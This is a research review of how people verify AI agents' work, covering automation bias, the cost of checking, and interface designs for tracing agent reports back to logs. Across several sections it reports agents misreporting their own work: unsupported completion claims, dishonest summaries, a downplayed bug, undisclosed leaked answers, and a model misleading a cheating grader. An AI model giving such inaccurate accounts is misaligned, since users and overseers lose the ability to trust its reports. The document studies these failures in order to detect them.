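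In the version with the most striking result, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This is less useful to designers than it looks, because the software had to detect where the AI had gone wrong in order to change the colour, and a product that could do that could correct the answer itself. In most real tasks, a display can only make the evidence easier to examine.

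Effort and attitudes towards AI can both affect how many errors people correct in the same task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations, some of them wrong. People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Those who felt more favourable towards AI also corrected fewer.

### Evidence that can settle the question

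A display can be quick to read and still not let the user check whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't help a user who can't use it to check the answer.

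They give two examples that use the same kind of display. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names the town, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. In the second, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are in the review, and the AI may well have relied on them, but a reader has to read the rest to find out that the label is wrong.

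Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments to find cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

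Some evidence lets users check only part of what they need to know. If an AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the user can tell that the path is wrong, but not whether the maze has a way out. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to pick the nearest one. They expect that showing the path to that exit wouldn't help much, because a person can't tell that it is the shortest without seeing the paths to the other two. Similarly, when an agent claims to have found the cheapest flight, a link to the airline's page can confirm the price, but the user would need to see the other fares to know that it is the lowest.

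### The arithmetic of checking

A simple formula combines the cost of a check with its power to find errors. Checking pays when

p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, h is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss from acting on the error, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly varied c, while Fok and Weld are concerned with h.

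Suppose 5% of an agent's reports contain an error that would take an hour to repair. Reading the reasoning trace takes four minutes and reveals half of the errors, so it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes of repair per report, and it is sensible for a user to skip it. Following a link to the exact passage behind a claim takes 20 seconds and reveals 80% of the errors, so it saves an average of 2.4 minutes, about seven times as long as it takes. But if the agent improves until only 0.5% of its reports contain an error, following the same link saves about 14 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes.

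| Check | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Value of the check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | 5% | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Following a link to the passage | 5% | 80% | 2.4 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Following the same link | 0.5% | 80% | 14 seconds | 20 seconds |

If accepting a wrong report would waste an hour, following the link is worthwhile when more than about 0.7% of reports are wrong, but reading the trace is worthwhile only when more than 13% are. At an error rate of 5%, the trace is worth reading if a mistake would waste more than 160 minutes, as one in a contract or a payment easily could.

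After the user follows the link and finds nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls from 5% to about 1%. If the trace would reveal half of the remaining errors, reading it is then worth only about 19 seconds of the user's time. So people who check one source and then stop may be acting reasonably, if the source was a good test of the answer.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If a check wrongly casts doubt on 2% of correct reports, and each false alarm wastes ten minutes, the average loss is about 12 seconds per report. This hardly matters when the check otherwise saves 2.4 minutes, but it cancels most of the benefit when the check saves 14 seconds.

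Users don't know p or h, and early checks help them learn how often the agent is wrong, so a new user should probably check more than the formula suggests. The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who bears the loss. An employee might skip a check to save four minutes and leave a client with a day's work to repair the damage, which is reasonable for the employee only if the client's time doesn't count.

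Accepting an occasional wrong answer isn't necessarily a failure of judgement if checking isn't worthwhile. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure of the answer should follow the AI, even though researchers would count this as overreliance in the rare case where the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge people by whether they rely on whoever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI.

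### When errors become rare

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group attributed most of the effect to a criterion shift, meaning people needed stronger evidence before they reported a target.

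Some of these misses are hasty responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer. Wolfe's group then found that it persisted in harder searches, even when people could correct their mistakes.

The finding probably also applies to a user who reads through a long log looking for anything odd, because that is a difficult search for a rare target. The problem may be worse for this user, since a screener knows what a knife looks like, while a wrong price looks just like a right one. The effect should be weaker when the user compares one number in a report with the same number on a linked page, because the user then knows exactly where to look and what should be there.

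Participants in a search experiment have to look at every image, but people who use AI can skip the check. More reliable AI could therefore lead people to check less often and less carefully. In the arithmetic above, h would fall along with p. If the linked check found only 60% of errors once they became rare, its value would drop from 14 seconds to 11.

Most laboratory studies of AI assistance can't show how large this effect is, because they use systems that are often wrong. The AI was wrong 20% of the time in both the maze and the tutoring experiments. Users of a product that makes far fewer errors would probably catch a smaller share of the errors than those participants did.

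Users might still be better off with a more reliable agent, even if they catch a smaller share of its errors. If 50 of every 1,000 reports are wrong and users catch half of the errors, 25 get through. If only five are wrong and users catch one in ten, an average of 4.5 get through. The improvement disappears if people then give the more reliable agent tasks where each mistake does much more damage.

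### Where the explanations disagree

The two accounts often predict the same behaviour, such as people checking less when an AI is usually right or when they are busy. The account based on effort and reward can also explain almost any result after the fact, by assuming that a mistake mattered little to participants or that checking was harder than it seemed. Researchers can test it only if they set the effort and rewards themselves, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

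Reminders are one way to test the two explanations. If people check only when the harm a mistake could do justifies the effort, adding the word "Verify" to an instruction should have little effect, because it doesn't make checking easier or mistakes more harmful. If the problem is inattention, the word should help, provided it makes people look at the instruments. Skitka found no effect, which favours the first explanation. The lesson about typical mistakes did help, perhaps because students came to expect more errors or learned where to look for them.

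The two accounts also disagree about the effect of placing evidence next to a claim. The cost account predicts that people will catch more errors if the evidence is quick to examine and can settle the question. The attention account predicts a much smaller benefit when people are occupied with something else. Skitka's first experiment supports the attention account here. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid's messages, and the students still followed most of the false instructions.

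The accounts also differ on why it could help to have users examine the evidence and give their own view before they see the AI's answer. If the answer draws attention away from the evidence, delaying it should help users focus on the evidence. If people skip checking because it takes effort, the delay helps mainly because they have already done the work, and many would skip that step if they could. The low rates of automation bias among the medical experts and at the Military Academy fit either explanation, because neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

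The effort of checking seems to better explain why people accept wrong output when they are reading one finished answer. They can give it full attention and mainly have to decide whether a check is worth the time. Divided attention is probably the better explanation when they are supervising several agents while doing other work. An agent's log may be only a glance away, as the gauges were, but the user is likely to be looking at another window when something goes wrong.

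## Does an agent's closing report say what it did?

A user who returns from another window will usually read the closing report first, and may read nothing else. A good report saves them from reading a long log. But the agent is reporting on its own work, so users need to know how much of that work the report covers and how often it is wrong. Researchers can measure coverage fairly well by comparing reports with logs, but they don't yet have a good estimate of how often reports are false in ordinary use.

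### How much of the work a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared plans, logs and closing reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers chose to share. The agents, mostly Claude Code, made 355,942 tool calls. A language model split each report into claims. Simple rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and a model decided the cases the rules couldn't settle.

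Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Omission averaged 0.906, meaning that reports referred to only 9.4% of what the agents did. Brevity alone explains most of this, and users want reports to be brief. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as one. Four claims about 59 actions therefore can't bring omission below 0.93, however informative they are.

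Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, meaning how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions it implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the list with the log:

F1 = 2 × (actions in both) ÷ (actions in the list + actions in the log)

A perfect list would score 1, and the average was 0.20. A short list limits this score too. If an agent took 59 actions, a list of four, all correct, would score 8 ÷ 63, or 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

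Both measures treat every action alike, so they can't show whether reports leave out what matters. The sessions included 1,148 commands of kinds that are hard to undo, such as recursive deletions. A report that mentions a deletion and skips fifty file reads is much better than one that does the reverse. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the model, gives an example of an important omission. A coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history and used it. The task didn't forbid this, but the agent's report presented a clean result without mentioning where it came from.

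Users also can't tell from a report's coverage whether the work went well. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

An agent often says what it will do before it starts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether its closing report describes that plan better than it describes the work. They turned the plan, the work and the report into sequences of action types. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of action types that appears in the same order in two of these records, even if other steps come between them.

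divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes the edit and never runs the tests, but reports that it read, edited and tested. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. All three reported steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so repair is also 1/3. A negative repair score would mean that the report was closer to the log than to the plan.

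Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a closing report, the median repair score was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. But repair scores rose strongly with divergence from the plan. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it. This relationship barely changed when the researchers accounted for the length of each record.

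Some of this may come from how the scores work. If a log lacks a common type of action, it will match both the plan and the report badly, which raises divergence and repair together. The researchers also classified plans and reports by their wording but log entries by the tool or command, so a plan and its report could look alike because of shared classification errors. The comparison covers only types of action, so it would count an edit to the wrong file as a match. The drift is a good reason to compare a report with the log when the agent has changed course, but it doesn't show that the report contains a false statement.

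### Claims with no action behind them

Finding false statements requires comparing individual claims with the log, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did by hand for 99 claims. One was the "All tests pass" report from the agent that had only searched the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. A third reported "Created PR #117", meaning a pull request, which proposes a change for others to review. It had inspected some automated test runs and read some files, but had never issued the command that creates a pull request.

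Other claims held up. One agent said it had posted a review comment, and the log contained the command that posted it.

These cases show that false completion claims happen, but not how often. The researchers chose the 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict their model judge gave, so unsupported claims may be overrepresented. The judge was also unreliable. It labeled 67% of the claims as supported, while the human coder labeled 36% as supported. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.185, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all the reports, the judge classified 35% of claims as unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure.

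The judge's mistakes matter for any product that uses a model to check another model's report. If we take the human coder's verdicts as correct, the judge caught 26 of 63 unsupported claims (41%) and wrongly rejected 7 of 36 supported ones (19%). A product that put a green tick beside each claim a judge like this accepted would therefore tick most of the unsupported claims, though a stronger model might do better.

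### False reports that developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work. The only more common problems were breaking an explicit instruction and misunderstanding what the developer wanted.

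In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent said it had reviewed everything and that all ten items were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database had no column for it. The false report was especially misleading because it came in response to a request to check the work.

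The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of reports. Tang and colleagues couldn't count false reports that developers believed, and those are the cases where an interface could help most. Their study also isn't independent of the one by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, because 5,785 of its sessions come from SWE-chat.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the number of episodes per user message fell over that period, so misreporting may not have become more common. Some of the growth in share may reflect a move to command-line agents, where misreporting accounted for 27% of episodes, compared with 20% in code editors. The upward trend wasn't statistically significant within either type of tool.

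### What developers of AI models test

In early 2025, the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so.

Anthropic now tests for the same failure with 500 prompts that ask a model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. Mythos 5 invented a result 13% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose prompts on which an earlier model had failed, so Mythos 5 probably invents results less often in ordinary use.

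Another test more closely resembles a closing report. Anthropic gives the model a transcript of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features, and asks it to summarise the work. Some requests are friendly and tell the model it did a great job. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failures. Most earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports a new rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Mythos 5.

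That is a large improvement, but neither percentage can be taken as the rate in everyday work. Anthropic selected transcripts in which the original model's summary had misled the user. The transcripts were also shorter than sessions with similar failures in real use, and the models were summarising work from earlier training runs. A model may report less carefully after hours of its own work.

A model can also disclose a problem and still play it down. Anthropic planted flaws in datasets or in the code that analysed them, and Mythos 5 noticed every flaw. In one case, a script counted two people with missing ages as zero years old. Mythos 5 called this a "convention" and kept it, though it noted that the zeros lowered the results. Opus 4.8 fixed the problem and explained the change. Nothing in the Mythos 5 report was false, but a hurried reader could easily miss that it was describing a bug.

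Asking a specific question can reveal what a report omits. In a test on Anthropic's own systems, models sometimes came across leaked answers. Even when told to report leaks, Mythos 5 did not do so in about 25% of the episodes where it had seen one. When asked directly in a follow-up message, Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. Outside a test, a user would have to suspect a problem before knowing what to ask.

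Evidence from everyday use is less precise. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, describes a model that skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Newer models still make false reports. In November 2026, in tests described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an automated grader flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The model's account made the grader seem at fault. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported, by enough to change what the solution did. The work is tentative, but it shows how a false report can mislead even someone looking for cheating.

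### Linking each claim to a tool call

Designers could make such comparisons easier by attaching each claim to the evidence for it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer trace a claim in the report back to the original records and open them. Software first copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A model then groups these records into units, such as a command with its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspection or testing. The model also adds labelled links, which might show that an edit produced a file, that a test checked the file, and that the test result supports a claim in the report.

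Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, to find the shortest path through a series of points in a given order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing points, added a safeguard, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run. LEDGER showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how far the tests supported the agent's claim that the work was complete.

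In the other session, an agent analysed air pollution by time of day. The links led from the reported pattern to the plot and tables, and then to the script that made them. They also showed that the script had failed on its first run and that the agent had fixed it.

These are demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers found more errors or measure how often the model drew the right links. If the model is as lenient as the judge in the SWE-chat study, it could attach a "supports" link to an unsupported claim. They therefore treat the links as a guide and keep the original records available.

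In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the agent links its answer to its tool results as it writes. For each sentence, it names a tool call, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes that part, condenses it or draws an inference from it.

In one example, a user asks when a manufacturer shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. The agent linked the manufacturer's name to a description of the image, and the date to a Google search. It had also run text recognition on the picture, but no sentence relied on the result. An ordinary log would have listed all three calls without showing that the text recognition contributed nothing to the answer.

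During training, a checker tests whether the cited call exists, whether the cited evidence is in that call's result, and whether the evidence supports the sentence. If any link fails a test, the model gets no reward, even for a correct answer. Yu and colleagues tested the trained model on 2,550 questions about pictures. It answered 78.2% correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same base model trained to use tools without creating links, and it made 30% fewer tool calls. Its score for traceable claims was 93.6%, up from 77.5% before the reward training.

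The results suggest that agents can learn to cite their own tool calls without becoming less accurate. But a traceable answer can still be wrong, for example if the image description names the wrong manufacturer. The study had no human readers, and a model judged whether the evidence supported each sentence. Yu and colleagues caution that a valid link doesn't prove the agent relied on the evidence. That limitation matters less to a user who only wants to check the answer.

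### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

The evidence a claim needs depends on whether it describes an action or an outcome. The edit in the log is enough to support "I edited the file." For "The bug is fixed," the edit shows that the agent tried to fix the bug, but only a test can show that it succeeded. An interface that linked both claims to the edit would make the second look better supported than it is.

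In the SWE-chat reports, 63% of claims were about actions and 32% about outcomes. The rest were about things the agent hadn't done, such as changing a settings file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if the log has no such action. Reports average about 1.2 outcome claims, so these marks needn't clutter the page.

| Claim in the report | Evidence needed in the log | Possible mark if it is missing |
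|---|---|---|
| "I edited the login file" | A successful edit to that file | "No edit found" |
| "I didn't change the settings" | No change to the settings file | A link to the change |
| "All tests pass" | A full test run after the last edit, with no failures | "No test run found after the last edit" |
| "The bug is fixed" | A test that reproduces the bug, failing before the edit and passing after it | "No test of this bug found" |
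| "Your table is booked" | A confirmation from the restaurant's site | "No confirmation found" |
| "No relevant papers exist" | Searches that cover the topic | "Based on one search" |

The last row resembles a case in Anthropic's system card. The company asked Mythos 5 to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but the model made one tool call and reported no relevant papers. A link to that call would look like evidence but wouldn't show that the search was thorough. Showing the number of searches would be more useful.

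When a coding agent reports "The bug is fixed," the software could look for test runs after the agent's last edit to the relevant code. If it found none, it would put "No test run found after the last edit" next to the claim. If it found any, it would show the tests' names and results, and whether any of them reproduced the bug. The user could then click a button to ask the agent to write the missing test.

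A test run can't support a claim about code that the agent changed afterwards. Similarly, in the case that Yang and colleagues describe, a health check of the previous version couldn't show that the new one was "deployed and healthy". Software can compare the times of an edit and a test without relying on a model's judgment.

Deciding whether a test covers the bug is harder. A suite of 200 tests can pass without any of them covering the login that failed. A program can record which lines of code each test runs, which would show if no test reached the edited lines. If a test did reach them, a person or a model still has to judge whether it checks the right thing. Given how lenient the SWE-chat judge was, the interface should show the user that test instead of only a tick.

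The software could also wrongly mark a true claim if the log is incomplete. The developer may have run the tests in another window, or a separate service may have run them. Tang and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked their model's first list of failures. They rejected 46% of the entries, and more than a third of those rejections involved work the agent had supposedly skipped but that could have happened outside the chat log. A mark should therefore read "No test run found in this session's log" rather than "Untested".

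Agents might also learn to avoid the mark by running a test that can't fail. Showing the test would help, but only for users who can read code. For others, the interface could show the outcome more directly, for instance with a screenshot of the repaired login page after someone has signed in.

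## Which displays of tool calls help people find an agent's errors?

A log helps someone check an agent's report only if they can find the relevant part and understand it. In early 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code displayed its tool calls, and many programmers complained that the agent had become harder to follow. Experiments with other displays suggest that helping people navigate a log is much easier than helping them catch more errors.

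### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to list each file the agent read and its number of lines. Tessl reported that version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and that users had to press a key to see the names. Searches appeared only as "Searched for 1 pattern". The file names appear while the agent is reading but vanish when the line collapses, according to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for an unofficial patch that restores them. A user who comes back later therefore sees only the count.

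Programmers on Hacker News explained how they had used the file names. The chief technology officer of one company wrote that files containing the word "payment" can belong to unrelated parts of a business. The officer wanted to see in the first three seconds whether Claude was reading the right ones, and then move on to other work. Another user had often interrupted the agent to give it more context after seeing which files it opened. Several asked what anyone could do with only a count such as "Read 3 files", which looks the same whether or not the agent read the right files.

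Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave Anthropic's reasons for the new display. When Claude Code launched, the agent could work alone for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. By early 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days, so a session contained far more tool calls, and a terminal window has little room to show them. Users had also told Anthropic that the output was overwhelming. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but he conceded that the team had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

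Anthropic first tried to fix this by changing an existing setting, verbose mode, to show the file names and leave out most of the other detail it used to include. Many users rejected the suggestion to use it because they remembered the old version, and Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed it.

The change was worse for people who can't skim. A screen-reader user told Boris Cherny that the screen reader speaks every line in turn, including any extra text. The user felt they now had to choose between "no information" and "all information", while the old list of file names had been a usable middle ground. Cherny replied that the revised verbose mode offered that same middle ground.

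Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company added a label in April to show when users are viewing the verbose transcript. It also gave the focus view, which shows only Claude's final message, its own command. Claude writes fuller summaries in this view because it has been told that users see nothing else. The extra detail is useful, but these users depend entirely on the summary and can't see what it leaves out.

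The dispute is good evidence of what some programmers wanted, though people who complain on a forum may not be typical. Anthropic's trial is evidence of what its own staff liked. According to Willison's notes, the Claude Code team releases only features that Anthropic employees keep using. People may keep using a display because it is pleasant to read, even if it hides mistakes. Neither side measured whether people caught more errors when they could see the file names.

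### What people missed in a detailed log

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues directly examined errors in three studies of the browser agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists every action, summarizes each group of actions and stores screenshots. They ran three tasks at once because people who use such agents expect to do something else while they wait.

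Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but many runs still ended with a wrong result. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list recipes with tuna, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving at the aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated the youth price. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer.

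The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

These numbers measure how well the person and the agent did together, not how often people detected errors, because some participants found a mistake but couldn't get the agent to fix it. The study also had no second display for comparison, but it does show how people miss things in a detailed log. Participants found the plan, the reasoning text and the screenshots repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Others saw a warning sign but didn't act on it. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

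### A flowchart, linked text or a checklist

In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a short text explaining the answer, with underlined phrases that participants could click to see the supporting screenshots. The third was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, such as a train ticket being for a Friday, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Every display came with highlighted screenshots, and the full log was available beside it.

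Participants imagined they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. With each display, they judged three answers, two of which were wrong. They could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Linked text | Checklist |
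|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct answers accepted | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Times people turned to the full log | 4 | 2 | 8 |

People using the checklist were best at both rejecting wrong answers and accepting correct ones, so it didn't simply make them more suspicious. With the usual correction for small samples, sensitivity (d') was about 2.1 for the checklist and 0.9 for both linked text and the flowchart. People caught more errors with linked text than with the flowchart, but they also rejected more correct answers, and on these numbers they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

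The evidence for the checklist is weak. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones. Its advantage in d' is only about 1.4 times its standard error, even if we treat every judgment as independent. People using the checklist also spent over two minutes longer on each answer and looked at the full log more often. That would count in its favour if the checklist prompted them to look, but they may have gone to the log only because the checklist confused them. One participant complained that its context was "very torn apart".

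Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for these measurements. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they thought each would help them check an answer, and Magentic-UI's full log came first on average. The researchers didn't test the full log by itself in this study, and people using it in the earlier study had missed important errors. When all 12 participants ranked the displays by overall preference, the full log came last.

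### Why a sensible process misleads people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

A flowchart of the aquarium task might show that the agent looked up ticket prices, looked up pass prices and subtracted one total from the other. Those are the right steps, but the flowchart would look the same if the agent had guessed the youth price or used the price for the wrong day. A reader can see that the method is right but can't tell whether the agent carried it out correctly.

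Seeing an agent's process does help people catch errors when a step is missing. In one task, the agent had to find reviews by people with children. A participant noticed that the agent had never read a review to check whether the reviewer had a child, and correctly rejected its answer. Another participant became suspicious whenever the agent took a different approach than they would have. Seeing the process can expose a bad method, but capable agents often choose a good method and then misread a page.

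Evidence can reassure people in the same way. When several screenshots supported one claim, some participants didn't open them all. Others missed something important but believed they had checked thoroughly.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising parts by putting the checklist on the same screen as the full log and linking each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each item had a green tick if the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each used this display for four answers and Magentic-UI's ordinary display for another four. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Unlike in the second study, the researchers balanced the tasks by varying the order and which tasks went with each display.

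The researchers reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| | Ordinary display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
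| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

The intervals are wide. The one for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the one for speed includes no change. The interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow, because it rests on 22 judgments by at most 12 people, some of whom contributed more than one.

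The new display slightly improved accuracy but didn't help people catch more errors. With each display, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%). Out of 48 judgments per display, they got 35 right with the ordinary one and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that this difference came from the correct answers, since people wrongly rejected two of them with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

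The confidence results are more worrying. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, and a careful user could treat that doubt as a reason to look again. With the new display, people were about equally sure in both cases, so they lost that warning sign. The numbers are too small to establish this firmly, but measuring accuracy alone would miss this harm.

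Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks helped raise participants' confidence, though they didn't test a version without them. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a tick that looked like the result of a check nobody had done. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident".

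People also chose to check what was easy to judge. They often went over the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. Everyone looked at the log at some point, but only half of the participants in the second study did. Putting the log and the checklist on one screen may have led more people to look at the log, but they didn't catch more errors than with the ordinary display.

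The study may underestimate how much the new display can help. Participants could browse the web, and many did the task themselves, which would have narrowed the gap between the displays. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. A good display might matter more to someone who has only a minute and doesn't intend to redo the task, but that would need a separate test.

### Finding a fact is easier than finding a mistake

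Two newer displays had much better results on a different kind of test. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office. Users can open an activity feed, a timeline of how the agent spent its time, the agent's terminal commands or a technical log. Eight people answered questions about long research runs, such as one in which an agent trained an image classifier. They averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the agent's standard dashboard.

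One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. Without that session, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. Participants saved the most time on questions about the files the agent had produced and how long each part of the work had taken.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching tree and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, half with the tree and half with the coding tool's ordinary text output. They got 95% right with the tree, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the text, taking 100 seconds per question.

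| Display | People | What they had to do | Time, old and new | Correct, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist linked to the log (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 | Decide whether an answer was right | 233 s, 221 s | 73%, 77% |
| AgentGUI (Zhao and colleagues) | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 145 s, 90 s | 80%, 93% |
| VibeTrace (Yan and colleagues) | 20 | Answer questions about a run, including where and why it failed | 100 s, 44 s | 76%, 95% |

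The studies gave participants different amounts of information. Participants in the AgentGUI study received a question and some guidance on where to look. VibeTrace came closer to testing error detection, since some of its questions asked participants to locate an error or explain its cause. But participants then knew from the question that there was an error, which a user returning to a finished task doesn't know.

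One of VibeTrace's examples also suggests which errors a tree can expose. A user asked an agent to compare two techniques and write up the result as a web page. The tree showed three steps in red, where the agent had hit a limit on web searches, sent a command that was too long and called a tool it didn't have. The user could see that later searches had worked, so the first failure hadn't mattered. The other two showed that the agent hadn't produced the web page because it had no tool for writing files.

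Software can colour these steps red because each call returned an error message. Guessing a youth price produces no error message, and neither does misreading a page that opened successfully. In VibeTrace, those steps would presumably look like any other. The tree should therefore be very good for finding out why an agent stopped or skipped something, but much less useful when the agent completed every step and got the wrong answer.

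Faster lookups can still lead to more checking. In the earlier arithmetic, a check that finds 80% of errors saves 144 seconds per report when 5% of reports are wrong. The check isn't quite worth doing if it takes 145 seconds, the time a question took with the dashboard, but it is if it takes 90. This assumes that the user knows which question to ask. Nobody has yet shown that a display like AgentGUI helps users catch more errors in ordinary use.

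### How developers spot-check

Few people read a log from beginning to end. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, most of them software engineers. Most of the 12 reviewed a run after it finished, while others followed the intermediate steps when a task was risky or ambiguous. They were wary of the agent's summaries, which could describe an action without giving any evidence of it, and preferred to see the actions themselves.

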